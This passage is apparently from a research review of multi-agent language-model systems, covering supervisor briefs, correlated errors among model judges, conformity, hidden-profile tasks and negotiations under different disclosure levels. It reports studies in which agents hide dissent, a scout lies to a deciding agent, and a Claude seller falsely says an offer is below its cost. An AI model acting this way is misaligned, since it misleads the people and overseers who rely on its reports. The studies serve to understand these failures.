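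The threshold is hard to separate from the choice of models, because the three strongest account for 15 of the 17 combinations above it. Sourati and colleagues found that a model's habits explained the results better than its score:

| Models | Habit when working alone | Change in accuracy with specialists | Cost per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Inspect the data | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
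| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Often answer without looking | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | Look, but give up or repeat steps | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini had similar average scores when working alone, at 21% and 25%. Adding specialists raised GPT-5.5's score by 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. The planner required evidence, which made GPT-5.5 look at data it would otherwise have ignored. Forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many model calls as the team, closed at most 37% of the gap between the single agent and the team.

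GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off by default, and simply turning it on raised its score on one benchmark from 37% to 72%. Without reasoning, its best score on that benchmark with any arrangement of specialists, descriptions and summaries was 63%. A low single-agent score is therefore a reason to find out why the agent fails before adding specialists.

The strong models' losses came mostly from tasks that combined a database with documents and web searches. Their specialists usually reached every source they needed, so missing data wasn't the main problem. But the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers, and on ambiguous questions the share of runs with stated assumptions fell from 23% to 8%. Condensing the results may have removed caveats that would have revealed a mistake.

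The study also tested fuller briefs directly. With specialists already in place, the planner passed each one the relevant parts of the data description. Average accuracy rose from 24.7% to 29.2% for Gemini and from 19.0% to 22.1% for GLM, but fell from 58.1% to 57.8% for GPT-5.5. As in the Beer Game, the weaker models benefited most.

### Detailed plans and departures from them

A brief can also vary in how closely it dictates the work. Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026), in *OptAgent*, studied this in a system for managing energy use in buildings, with 11 specialists and 72 tools. They ran 53 test requests with 25 pairings of supervisor and specialist models, under three kinds of planning:

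| Planning | What the supervisor reads and writes | Right tools | Right settings |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Detailed, one stage | Reads full descriptions of every tool, then names tools and settings in each brief | 22% | 34% |
| Detailed, two stages | Picks tools from a list of names, reads only those descriptions, then writes the same kind of brief | 69% | 70% |
| Goals only | States each goal and leaves tools and settings to the specialist | 64% | 63% |

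One-stage and two-stage planning gave specialists the same kind of detailed brief, so the large difference between them came from how much the supervisor had to read. Too much context can make the supervisor's plan worse before it reaches any specialist. GPT-4o mini, the strongest supervisor in the test, could still exceed 90% accuracy with one-stage planning, which supports the view that better models can handle longer contexts. Goals-only briefs were nearly as accurate as the two-stage method but took about 36% longer, because each specialist had to work out its own approach.

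Jiang and colleagues then compared plans with actions in the 2,650 runs that used detailed briefs. Specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of these runs, with an average accuracy of 52.5%. Accuracy was 26.2% lower when they departed from it. In most departures, the specialist left out a tool, and accuracy dropped the most in these cases, by 39.1%. Changing only a tool's settings raised accuracy by 9.9%, perhaps because a specialist could correct details that the supervisor had got wrong.

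These figures overstate the benefit of following the plan. The benchmark scored each run against a list of expected tools and steps, so a specialist that left a tool out of a correct plan scored lower even if it had a good reason. The specialists also chose when to depart from the plan, and some may have done so because the request was already going badly. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models had between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, so a current specialist might make better decisions about when to depart from its plan.

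A supervisor can also correct its briefs as the work proceeds. *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared a supervisor that writes each message after seeing the latest results with OWL, a system whose designers fixed the routing rules in advance. Each solved 106 of 165 GAIA tasks when every agent ran on Grok 4.1 Fast. When the specialists ran on the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the adaptive supervisor solved 105 and OWL solved 91.

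In one example, a web specialist reported that it couldn't find the oldest closed issue in a software project. The supervisor replied with an exact search query, and the specialist then found the issue. Better briefs may have kept the weaker specialists on track, although the two systems also recovered from failures differently. OWL often replanned the whole task and repeated finished work.

### Supervisors that learn what to pass on

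The supervisors described so far rely on general ability and a prompt. Several groups instead train the supervisor so it learns from experience which background information helps.

The simplest method is imitation. Ruan and colleagues collected about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash supervising specialists and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to copy its decisions. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5% with the same specialists, while the cost per task nearly doubled. The trained supervisor made 56% more attempts, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than better briefs.

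In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), a supervisor learns by trial and error to write a plan that includes the information policy. The plan has three lists: the subtasks, the specialist for each one, and the earlier results that specialist will see. In the release case, the third list might give the lawyer the security reviewer's report but not the tester's. The supervisor gets no reward for a plan that the software can't read.

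*Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a later system that uses the same lists. Its training compares several attempts at the same task and makes the supervisor more likely to repeat the better ones. The lists are easy to inspect, but a specialist receives each earlier result either in full or not at all. Ren and colleagues also point out that the Conductor settles its plan before work begins, so it can't respond to surprises.

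*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* lets specialists ask for a better brief midway through a task if something unexpected comes up. It gives a simple argument for not waiting until they finish. Suppose a specialist works for at least H steps before it reports, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and the supervisor must respond within d steps to fix it. The chance of a timely response is then at most d/H, or 25% when H is 40 and d is 10.

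The same requests provide training data, in a method called On-Policy Orchestration Distillation:

1. The supervisor writes a brief with a goal, selected context, a set of tools and a limit on steps.
2. The specialist works until it finishes or meets an obstacle, such as an ambiguous goal. It can then pause and request a change, with evidence.
3. The supervisor revises the brief or stops the specialist. After a revision, the specialist continues with its own history intact.
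4. The supervisor's underlying model reviews the original brief, the specialist's actions and the request, and judges whether the brief caused the problem. An unclear goal counts against the brief, but a user's change of mind doesn't.
5. If the brief was at fault, the model writes a hint about how to improve it.
6. The model returns to the original decision with the hint in its context. Its probabilities for what to write next now favour a better brief.
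7. Training moves the supervisor's probabilities without the hint towards those it had with the hint. A second part of the training gives more weight to decisions from successful runs.

For example, a security reviewer might ask who is allowed to open the exported files. The supervisor would get a hint to include the relevant contract clause, and after enough such cases it should include the clause without being asked.

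Across three benchmarks covering research, digital assistance and software engineering, letting specialists request changes improved task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative. The training method improved small supervisors by an average of 10% relative to other ways of training them. Specialists can request changes to goals, tools and step limits as well as context, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better context.

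The method also depends on specialists noticing that something is missing. A reviewer that doesn't know about the contract has no reason to ask for it, so the supervisor gets no hint that it left the clause out. The supervisor could learn to include the clause only from the reward for finishing the whole task, and that reward doesn't identify which brief was at fault.

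## Experiments on combining what specialists report

Specialists who read the same material tend to make the same mistakes. If the supervisor gives them different material, their errors are more likely to cancel when it combines their reports. But each specialist then sees only part of the evidence, which can lead several of them to the same wrong answer.

### How separate errors cancel

Suppose n specialists each estimate how many days it would take to fix the export feature. Each estimate has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the estimates then has variance

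r + (1 − r)/n.

Adding specialists reduces (1 − r)/n but does not change r, the correlation between their errors. With three specialists, the variance is 0.33 if their errors are uncorrelated and 0.73 if r is 0.6.

Letting the specialists share notes would probably raise the correlation, but it could also make each of them better informed. Suppose sharing raises the correlation from 0 to 0.6 and cuts each specialist's variance from 1 to 0.6. The supervisor's average then has a variance of 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44, which is worse than the 0.33 it would get by keeping the specialists apart, even though each one is more accurate. Sharing would have to cut each variance below about 0.45 to improve the average.

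The case for separation assumes that separate specialists make unrelated errors. If their errors already have a correlation of 0.4, the average of three estimates has a variance of 0.6, and the same sharing improves the average, so the case is much weaker for specialists that would make similar mistakes anyway.

### How much language models' errors overlap

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. Each model judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With this correlation, the variance formula gives the average of nine judges 0.46 times the variance of a single judge, the same as for about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to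 about 2.6 independent ones.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. The predicted accuracy for a vote among independent judges was about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But in a separate test on choosing the better of two responses, the judges' votes were also equivalent to about two independent votes.

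Other subjects show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more correlated.

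Specialists that run on the same model may overlap even more. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

Using models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it may help less than expected. If two specialists wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

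p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

For example, suppose two specialists each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one specialist with an equally accurate one that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Replacing it with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%.

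Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found this weak effect in practice in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 models. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

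Their study also suggests a simple check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A supervisor can ask two specialists, in separate questions, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. If both specialists accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Voting cannot find the right answer if no model proposes it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that none of them solved. That is 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 is a small number. A system that can only pick one of these models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%. This limit does not apply to a supervisor that combines facts from different reports,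 because it can reach a conclusion that no specialist proposed.

### What discussion does to separate answers

If specialists see one another's answers, some will adopt the majority view. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. On average, the models abandoned their own judgment for that answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when told to reason first.

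Meaningless group labels changed how often a model followed a wrong majority. Without the reasoning step, a model labeled "Group Blue" did so 16.4% of the time when its peers were also labeled blue and 4.2% when they were labeled green. A supervisor that has to show specialists one another's answers might do well to leave out who gave them.

Agents also change their answers without peer influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice questions. Where the agents disagreed, the researchers asked each one to reconsider without showing it anything from its peers, and 37% of answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw what the others had chosen. These switches corrected 349 errors, introduced 295 and replaced one wrong answer with another 316 times.

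On the questions with disagreement, seeing the peers' full reasoning raised individual accuracy to 45.9%, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But as in the example with three estimates, the combined answer did not improve. The majority vote across all the questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the discussion used 57% more tokens.

Agreement after a discussion can also be partly superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that in all four models tested, agents that gave in to a majority still represented their original premise in their internal activations. A supervisor can't normally read those activations, but it can record each specialist's answer before showing that specialist the others' answers.

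### Hidden profiles

Separate answers help little if the specialists are all wrong because each lacks the others' evidence. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that everyone has favour the wrong option, while facts that only one member has favour the right one.

In the release case, suppose every brief includes two facts in favour of shipping version 4.2: the automated tests pass, and customers are waiting for the feature. Each specialist also finds one fact against it. The tester finds that the links stay live for thirty days, the security reviewer finds that they need no login, and the lawyer finds that only named staff may open files with bank details. For simplicity, every fact counts equally.

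| | Tester | Security reviewer | Lawyer | All facts together |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Facts in favour of shipping | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Facts against | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Recommendation | Ship | Ship | Ship | Hold back |

If the supervisor asks only for recommendations, all three specialists recommend shipping. Each has reasoned correctly from what it knows, so a better model or more specialists with the same kind of briefs would not change the outcome.

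Human groups often fail such tests. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 review of many experiments found that groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts than on unique ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Language models have the same difficulty. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it.

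Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tried to explain when a discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. If it hides its view, it comes to adopt the majority's answer with probability a. Agents that speak openly and see disagreement may reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than away from it. A small correct minority grows only if

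c < γ/(γ + a).

For example, with γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, discussion can recover from a wrong majority only if agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. On three of four benchmarks, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above this threshold, and the fourth showed no clear pattern. The experiments measured hidden disagreement by comparing an agent's public answer with its reply to a private question, but the private reply may not reveal what a model "really" believes.

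Mansuri and colleagues also found that reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. The weaker GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. Specialists can therefore leave out important facts even when they have no conflicting goals that would lead them to report strategically.

### What a supervisor would change

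Anthropic's groups consisted of peers, so a member with the decisive fact had to mention it and then persuade a majority. In a supervisor system, a specialist with that fact only has to persuade the supervisor, which can also discount reports that only repeat facts from the briefs it wrote. But the supervisor still needs the specialists to report what they found, and a specialist may leave out a fact if nothing in its context shows that the others lack it.

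HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, provides some evidence about which part matters most. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that groups from 15 models averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. They then tried several changes on 18 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
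| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts per round and a reason to doubt the leading option, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent discloses everything before the discussion | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Full disclosure nearly solved the problem, so the main difficulty was getting agents to share their facts. A supervisor that only summarises what specialists volunteer would resemble the extra agent, which helped GPT-4.1 much less than Gemini. Asking for specific facts and objections worked well with both models, and a supervisor could include that request in every brief.

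The benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller than these figures. Li and colleagues created most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts but not with some of them missing. Each agent also had very little to disclose, whereas a real specialist might have read hundreds of pages. None of the arrangements gave the final decision to a supervisor.

A coordinator may help a group without knowing the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied 138 three-person groups choosing a job candidate. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement, but had no information about the candidates beyond what the members wrote. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with this help and 32.6% of those without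 it.

A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the model made unanimity more likely, so part of that gain may come from agreement alone. When the model addressed the whole group, people also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

### One lying informant among four

A supervisor that takes every report seriously can be misled by a false one. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' information partly overlapped, so lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

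This setup is closer to a supervisor system than the discussion groups were, because one agent received all the reports and made the decision. In the route-choosing version, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

Making a supervisor more suspicious of everything would reduce the damage from the lying scout, but it would make hidden profiles harder to solve. A supervisor that ignored any claim made by only one specialist would reject many of the lies, but it would also miss the security reviewer's finding that the links need no login. If it believed every such claim, it would catch the login problem but accept the lies.

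A more selective rule could handle both cases. The supervisor should doubt a claim when other specialists examined the same thing and found something different. If nobody else examined it, their silence is not evidence against the claim. One of Anthropic's comparison strategies uses a similar rule, ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it.

To apply this rule, the supervisor has to know what each specialist examined, and some of their work has to overlap. For example, the supervisor might give two specialists access to the export code but give only one of them, the lawyer, access to the contract. No other specialist could then check the lawyer's claim about the contract, so the supervisor might ask for the exact clause. A hostile specialist could also avoid detection by lying only about things that no other specialist can see.

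### Asking for the missing evidence

When each specialist has a different piece of the evidence, even perfectly calibrated opinions may be useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it sees. The agents therefore learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities and need to share the types to find out whether they match.

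In a larger version with 60 cases, the best possible combination of the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three agents each had a separate noisy reading of the same machine. The release case is more like the connectors, because the missing login breaches the contract only when combined with the lawyer's clause. The supervisor should therefore ask for facts as well as a verdict when one specialist's finding can change the meaning of another's.

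Asking a precise question first can also help. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent knew an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With only 64 tokens for messages, sending the code first led to the right answer in all 100 cases. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the system got 74 right. The advantage disappeared when software compressed the whole manual to fit within the limit.

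Asking first helps only if the agents do it properly. A smaller model, Gemma, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with the question-first method, giving 35 correct answers against 37. Sending everything also had a drawback. With a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters received the full text but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when it had more room to reason.

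Harder problems require a series of questions. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir gave a supervisor a logic puzzle about four houses and divided the clues among three specialists (*On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*). One specialist knew that David didn't live in the first house. Bob and Carol already had other houses, so Alice had to live there, and another specialist's clue then showed that the house was red. The supervisor couldn't see the clues, so it had to use the shared record of what remained possible to decide whom to ask next.

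The supervisor solved the puzzle with language models as specialists, but with strict logic programs it kept asking similar questions and stalled after five useful rounds. The language models succeeded partly by breaking the rules, since between 11% and 19% of their checked deductions didn't follow from the clues they had. The logic programs made no such errors, but they never made the lucky guesses that helped the other system progress. Because this was a single puzzle, the result is only a warning that a correct final answer doesn't prove the supervisor combined the evidence properly.

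### Agreement and accuracy

A supervisor might treat agreement among specialists as a sign that it can stop asking questions. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested how well agreement tracks accuracy in groups that had to decide how many workers to hire. Each agent had a private fact, and the group's decision was the median of its members' estimates. In one task the agents only had to combine their facts, while in the other they also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled.

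| Task and messages | Decision accurate | Members agree | Both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Combine facts, with explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Combine facts, numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Reconcile facts, with explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconcile facts, numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Each row covers 240 runs with six models. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy in the simple task with explanations, but in the harder one, 72 groups had an accurate median while their members still disagreed. A supervisor that waited for agreement would have held back those answers. When agents on the harder task exchanged only numbers, 37 of the 38 groups that agreed were wrong.

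More discussion didn't always help. On the harder task with explanations, 193 groups reached an accurate decision at some point, and 37 of them later switched to an inaccurate one at least once. A supervisor may do better to check whether the reports account for all the known facts than to keep the discussion going until everyone gives the same number.

A team can answer a question correctly while errors remain in the supervisor's notes. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave medical and disaster-response questions to teams in which one agent held misleading evidence. The teams answered 64.7% of questions correctly on average, but identified the misleading source only 14.3% of the time. Many questions could be answered without the false facts, so the errors stayed in the shared record. When the researchers used such records to write broader treatment plans, 43%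 of the plans conflicted with plans based on the correct record.

A supervisor that reuses its notes in later briefs would pass on the same errors. Wan and colleagues reduced the problem by having other agents check conflicting claims and then verifying each shared fact before any agent answered the question. This improved task accuracy by an average of 17.6% in relative terms, and the accuracy of the shared record by 82.9%. Their main test always had exactly one misleading source, which makes the search easier than it would be for a supervisor that doesn't know whether any specialist is wrong.

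## Experiments on disclosure among agents with rival interests

In most of the experiments so far, the specialists shared a task, so extra information could hurt only by distracting or misleading them. When agents have different goals, economic theory predicts another kind of harm, because one agent can use a fact against another. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* by having language models trade for their own benefit. Exact information about the other side lowered joint gains for some models and raised them for others. Giving that information to a mediator that aimed to maximize total gain worked well.

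A buyer's agent may know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs that limit to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learns the limit can tell how much more to ask for. People have already delegated such deals to agents on a small scale. In December 2025, about seventy Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade for them for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

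### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly by having copies of the same model deal with one another. They used three kinds of market:

- **Trade:** two agents exchange two goods. Each holds more of the good that the other prefers, both can see who holds what, and they have up to eight messages to agree.
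- **Bargaining:** a seller and a buyer take turns proposing a price for one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages.
- **Double auction:** three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The highest bidder is paired with the seller asking least, and so on down the list. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

The researchers varied what each agent knew about the others and kept everything else the same:

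| Market | Own values only | Coarse information adds | Exact information adds |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trade | What each good is worth to the agent | Which good the other agent prefers | What each good is worth to the other agent |
| Bargaining | The agent's own cost or value | Confirmation that some price would benefit both | The other agent's cost or value |
| Double auction | The agent's own cost or value | The order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost | Every value and cost |

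The researchers knew the true values, so they could calculate the best possible result in each market and score the agents against it. Candidate quality, Q, is the score of the best offer that any agent made, counting only offers that leave nobody worse off. In auctions, Q is the score the group would have reached if every profitable pair formed by the submitted prices had traded. Realised performance, W, is the score of what the agents did. The realisation gap is L = Q − W. For example, if somebody proposes a trade worth 95% of the maximum and the agents settle for one worth 75%, the gap is 20 points.

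In trade and auctions, the score is the agents' joint gain as a share of the maximum. In bargaining, every completed sale of a given item creates the same joint gain, so the score measures how evenly the two sides divide it. For a seller with cost c, a buyer with value v and a price p, it is

W = 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a failure to agree scores 0.

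### Results with coarse and exact information

The table shows joint gains as a share of the maximum for some of the models:

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Exact information |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
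| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

In trade, the two models in the table that gained from exact information had done poorly without it. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve and more room to decline. In auctions, exact information lowered joint gains for nine of the ten models and raised them only for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

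Exact information can look beneficial if success means only completing deals. With six messages, it raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, so the pairs captured all the available gains. But the average score of those agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, equivalent to a split of about 96–4. Seven of the ten models had higher overall scores with exact information in six-message negotiations, including GPT-6 Sol, which rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

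### How exact values reduce joint gains

Sharing exact values can help agents find a good deal, but it also lets each agent see how large a share it can demand. In a market like those in the study, agent A holds two units of X and one of Y, and agent B holds one unit of X and two of Y. Each X is worth 30 to A and 80 to B, and each Y is worth 70 to A and 20 to B.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
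| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One X for one Y | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Two X for two Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| One X for two Y | 110 | 40 | 150 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, it can work out that an even swap of two X for two Y helps both of them, but it can't tell whether B would give two Y for one X. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 40 from that trade, so it has a reason to insist on it. A gains 30 more than it would from the even swap, and B gains 80 less.

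In all 90 trade markets, the best result was an even swap of everything that each agent held in abundance. A capable model could find that swap from the rankings alone, so it mainly learned from exact values how hard it could bargain. In one published set of conversations, which matches the three rows of the table, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swapped one for one when they knew only their own values, two for two with rankings, and one for two with exact values. That set was selected as an illustration, and on average Sonnet did better with exact values.

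Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the other agent's gain and the joint gain. In markets where B had more room to press its advantage, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. B's gains rose by 11.1% of the maximum joint gain, while A's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers with exact values, but joint gains in its negotiations still rose.

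In auctions, almost all the loss came from buyers bidding less than sellers asked. Q stayed above 99% for every model, so the right buyers and sellers were paired. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. Any price in between would work if both submitted it, but they get one try and can't talk. A buyer that knows the seller's cost might bid 45, and a seller that knows the buyer's value might ask for 75, so the trade fails. When agents had exact values, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. The losses were largest in markets with wide gaps between cost and value, while several models completed more trades with exact information when the gaps were narrow.

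Keeping values private also has drawbacks, because agents can't check what they hear. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 said that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The GPT-5.1 buyer believed this, raised its offer to 26 and was refused, although both would have gained from the deal. Sonnet also tried to accept prices that would have lost it money in 8 of 90 negotiations when it knew only its own value or cost, in 5 with coarse information and in none with exact information.

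The instructions probably made the agents more demanding. The trade prompt told them to calculate the other side's gain from each serious offer whenever they had exact values, and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. All the main runs used low reasoning effort. The reported uncertainty covers differences between markets but not variation in a model's answers across repeated runs of the same market.

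### When more detail helps

With ten goods instead of two, exact values improved on rankings for all ten models' best offers and for nine models' final results. Theexception was GPT-6 Sol, whose final result barely changed. GPT-5.1's joint gains rose from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. In these markets, swapping everything held in abundance achieved only 43% to 72% of the maximum, so agents had to work out which goods to leave out, and rankings don't contain enough information for that. The test used only six basic markets, each played twice with the names of the goods swapped.

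Conversation can partly replace disclosure, because agents can learn through questions and offers what the researchers haven't told them. When the limit rose from two messages to twelve, the joint gains of GPT-5.1 agents in trade rose by 30.6 percentage points if they knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points if they also knew each other's exact values.

Longer talks also made bargaining with exact values fairer. With two messages, the first agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and GPT-5.1 sellers who went first took 97.3% of the gains. With six messages, they took 74.5%. The average score of Claude Opus 5.5's agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Much of the unfairness therefore came from giving agents exact values and too little time to respond. Grok 4.7 was an exception, since its sellers who went first still took 98.7% with six messages.

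Results for one model don't always hold when that model interacts with a different one. In auctions, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with exact information against copies of itself, but worse with each of three other models. All six pairings in that test lost 4.9 to 14.6 points.

Informing only some of the agents may also be enough. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the Beer Game in which each firm minimised its own costs. They found that sharing information between two neighbouring firms brought benefits comparable to sharing it along the whole chain.

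### A mediator with exact values

The clearest reversal came when a third agent, the mediator, received the exact values. *AI Mediators* (2025) explains that game theorists use "mediator" for an entity that shapes the rules of a game to steer self-interested agents towards socially desirable outcomes. In Erdogan and colleagues' test, the mediator was another copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the two agents' total gain. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if each agent privately accepted it.

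The researchers tested the mediator with four models on 30 of the two-good markets. Exact values helped the mediator find trades close to the maximum joint gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, exact values made them more demanding, and all four models did better with rankings.

The mediator did worse than direct negotiation when it had only rankings or less information. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of dialogue, since negotiators can learn from each other's offers while the mediator has only the information it was given. But the lack of dialogue can't fully explain the results with rankings. The best trade was always an even swap, and rankings are enough to show that both agents would gain from it, so the mediator could have proposed it without dialogue. The test also changed the goal, the prompt and the form of the negotiation, as well as who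 received the information, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A mediator that lacks information could ask the parties for it. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tried this with 344 people, who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one group of pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence after they had reached a deal. A second agent read both interviews and drafted a replacement deal, which took effect only if both people accepted it. Both accepted in 87% of pairs. The new deals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

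People in this group rated their final agreements 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had no mediator. Some of that difference could come from the extra attention, because the comparison group had no second stage. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that the proposals were close to the best possible.

Yang and Nyarko explain that the interviews came after the deal because both sides share the benefits of disclosure, but only the person who discloses risks being exploited. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while negotiating the price, since the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the mediator can add a quick transfer to the deal.

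### From a mediator to a supervisor

The mediator is the arrangement in these markets most like a supervisor. It has a goal for the whole group and can use facts about every agent without passing them on. In a hypothetical example, the tester and the security reviewer in the release case share 40 tool calls, and each tries to get as many as it can. The tester needs at least 10 and the reviewer at least 25. If each learns the other's minimum, the tester might demand 15 and the reviewer 30, a total of 45. A supervisor that knows both minimums can meet them and give the remaining 5 calls to whichever check needs them more.

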